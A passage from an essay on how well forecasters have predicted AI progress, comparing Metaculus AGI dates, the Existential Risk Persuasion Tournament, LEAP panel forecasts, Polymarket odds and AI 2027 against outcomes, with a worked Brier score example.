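| Late October 2025 | September 2027 | June 2033 |
| Late July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

A forecast should normally move later as time passes without the event. If an event has the same chance of happening each year, each year without it moves the median date a year later. Four such years would have moved the 2022 dates to 2032 and 2044. Instead, the weak AGI date hardly changed and the general AI date moved ten years earlier. Most of the movement in the weak AGI date came before those four years. According to Hadshar, one tournament team noted that the date had moved six years closer during 2022.

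Judged by today's forecasts, the predictions made in 2020 were far too late, and so was the one made in 2022 for general AI. The 2022 prediction for weak AGI still looks reasonable. But neither question has resolved, so even the current dates could prove too early.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The median superforecaster expected a system that could pass four tests by 2060, and the median expert expected it by 2046. The tests resembled those in Metaculus's general AI question, except that the system had to learn Montezuma's Revenge instead of building a model car. On the same day, Metaculus forecasters expected a system that could pass their version of the tests by 2040. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2030. Less than three months later, Samotsvety, a group of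 experienced forecasters, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, though it defined AGI by a Turing test.

Some of the tournament's shorter questions have resolved, and the institute published the results in 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts in the field had given 8.6%. AI systems reached it that July. The two groups also underestimated AI on three benchmarks:

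| Chance given to a score at least as high as AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as one if the event happens and zero if it doesn't. Scores range from zero (perfect) to one (worst), and always answering 50% gives 0.25. On the Olympiad, the superforecasters scored (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95 and the experts 0.84. The experts did better, but both groups did much worse than if they had answered 50%.

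Astral Codex Ten says that AI experts have previously outperformed superforecasters at predicting the course of AI. This may be because some participants in the tournament argued from about 75 years of failed optimistic predictions, while others extrapolated from the latest models. Relying on history is often wise in forecasting, but it works badly when the pace of change is new. One team recognized this risk, writing that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI".

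The institute's newer panel, LEAP, has also underestimated AI progress in mathematics. In 2025, its experts gave about a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Spread evenly over those years, that is about 4% a year, but by late 2026 computers had checked AI-assisted proofs for two of the problems. The superforecasters who in autumn 2026 gave a 10% chance of another Millennium solution by the end of the year were less wrong, since events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen. Nobody can grade LEAP's AGI dates yet. Its median superforecaster now expects AGI three years before its median expert does, whereas in 2022 superforecasters expected it later than experts did, so the finding that superforecasters predict slower progress may already be out of date.

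Forecasts that are too late are also easier to catch, because the mistake is clear as soon as AI reaches the milestone, while a forecast that is too early can't fail until its date has passed. Some early forecasts have already failed. In early 2025, Polymarket traders gave a 27% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI that year, and it didn't. One miss at 27% is weak evidence of a mistake, but more such errors may appear as the 2027 and 2028 deadlines pass.

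*AI 2027* is the clearest example of a forecast that was too fast, since measurable progress in 2025 was only about 65% of the pace it predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, but they had written down enough numbers beforehand to make the error visible.

Their group then made the opposite mistake with its summer 2026 model, which gave very low odds to the speed-up in AI progress that the group estimated in November.
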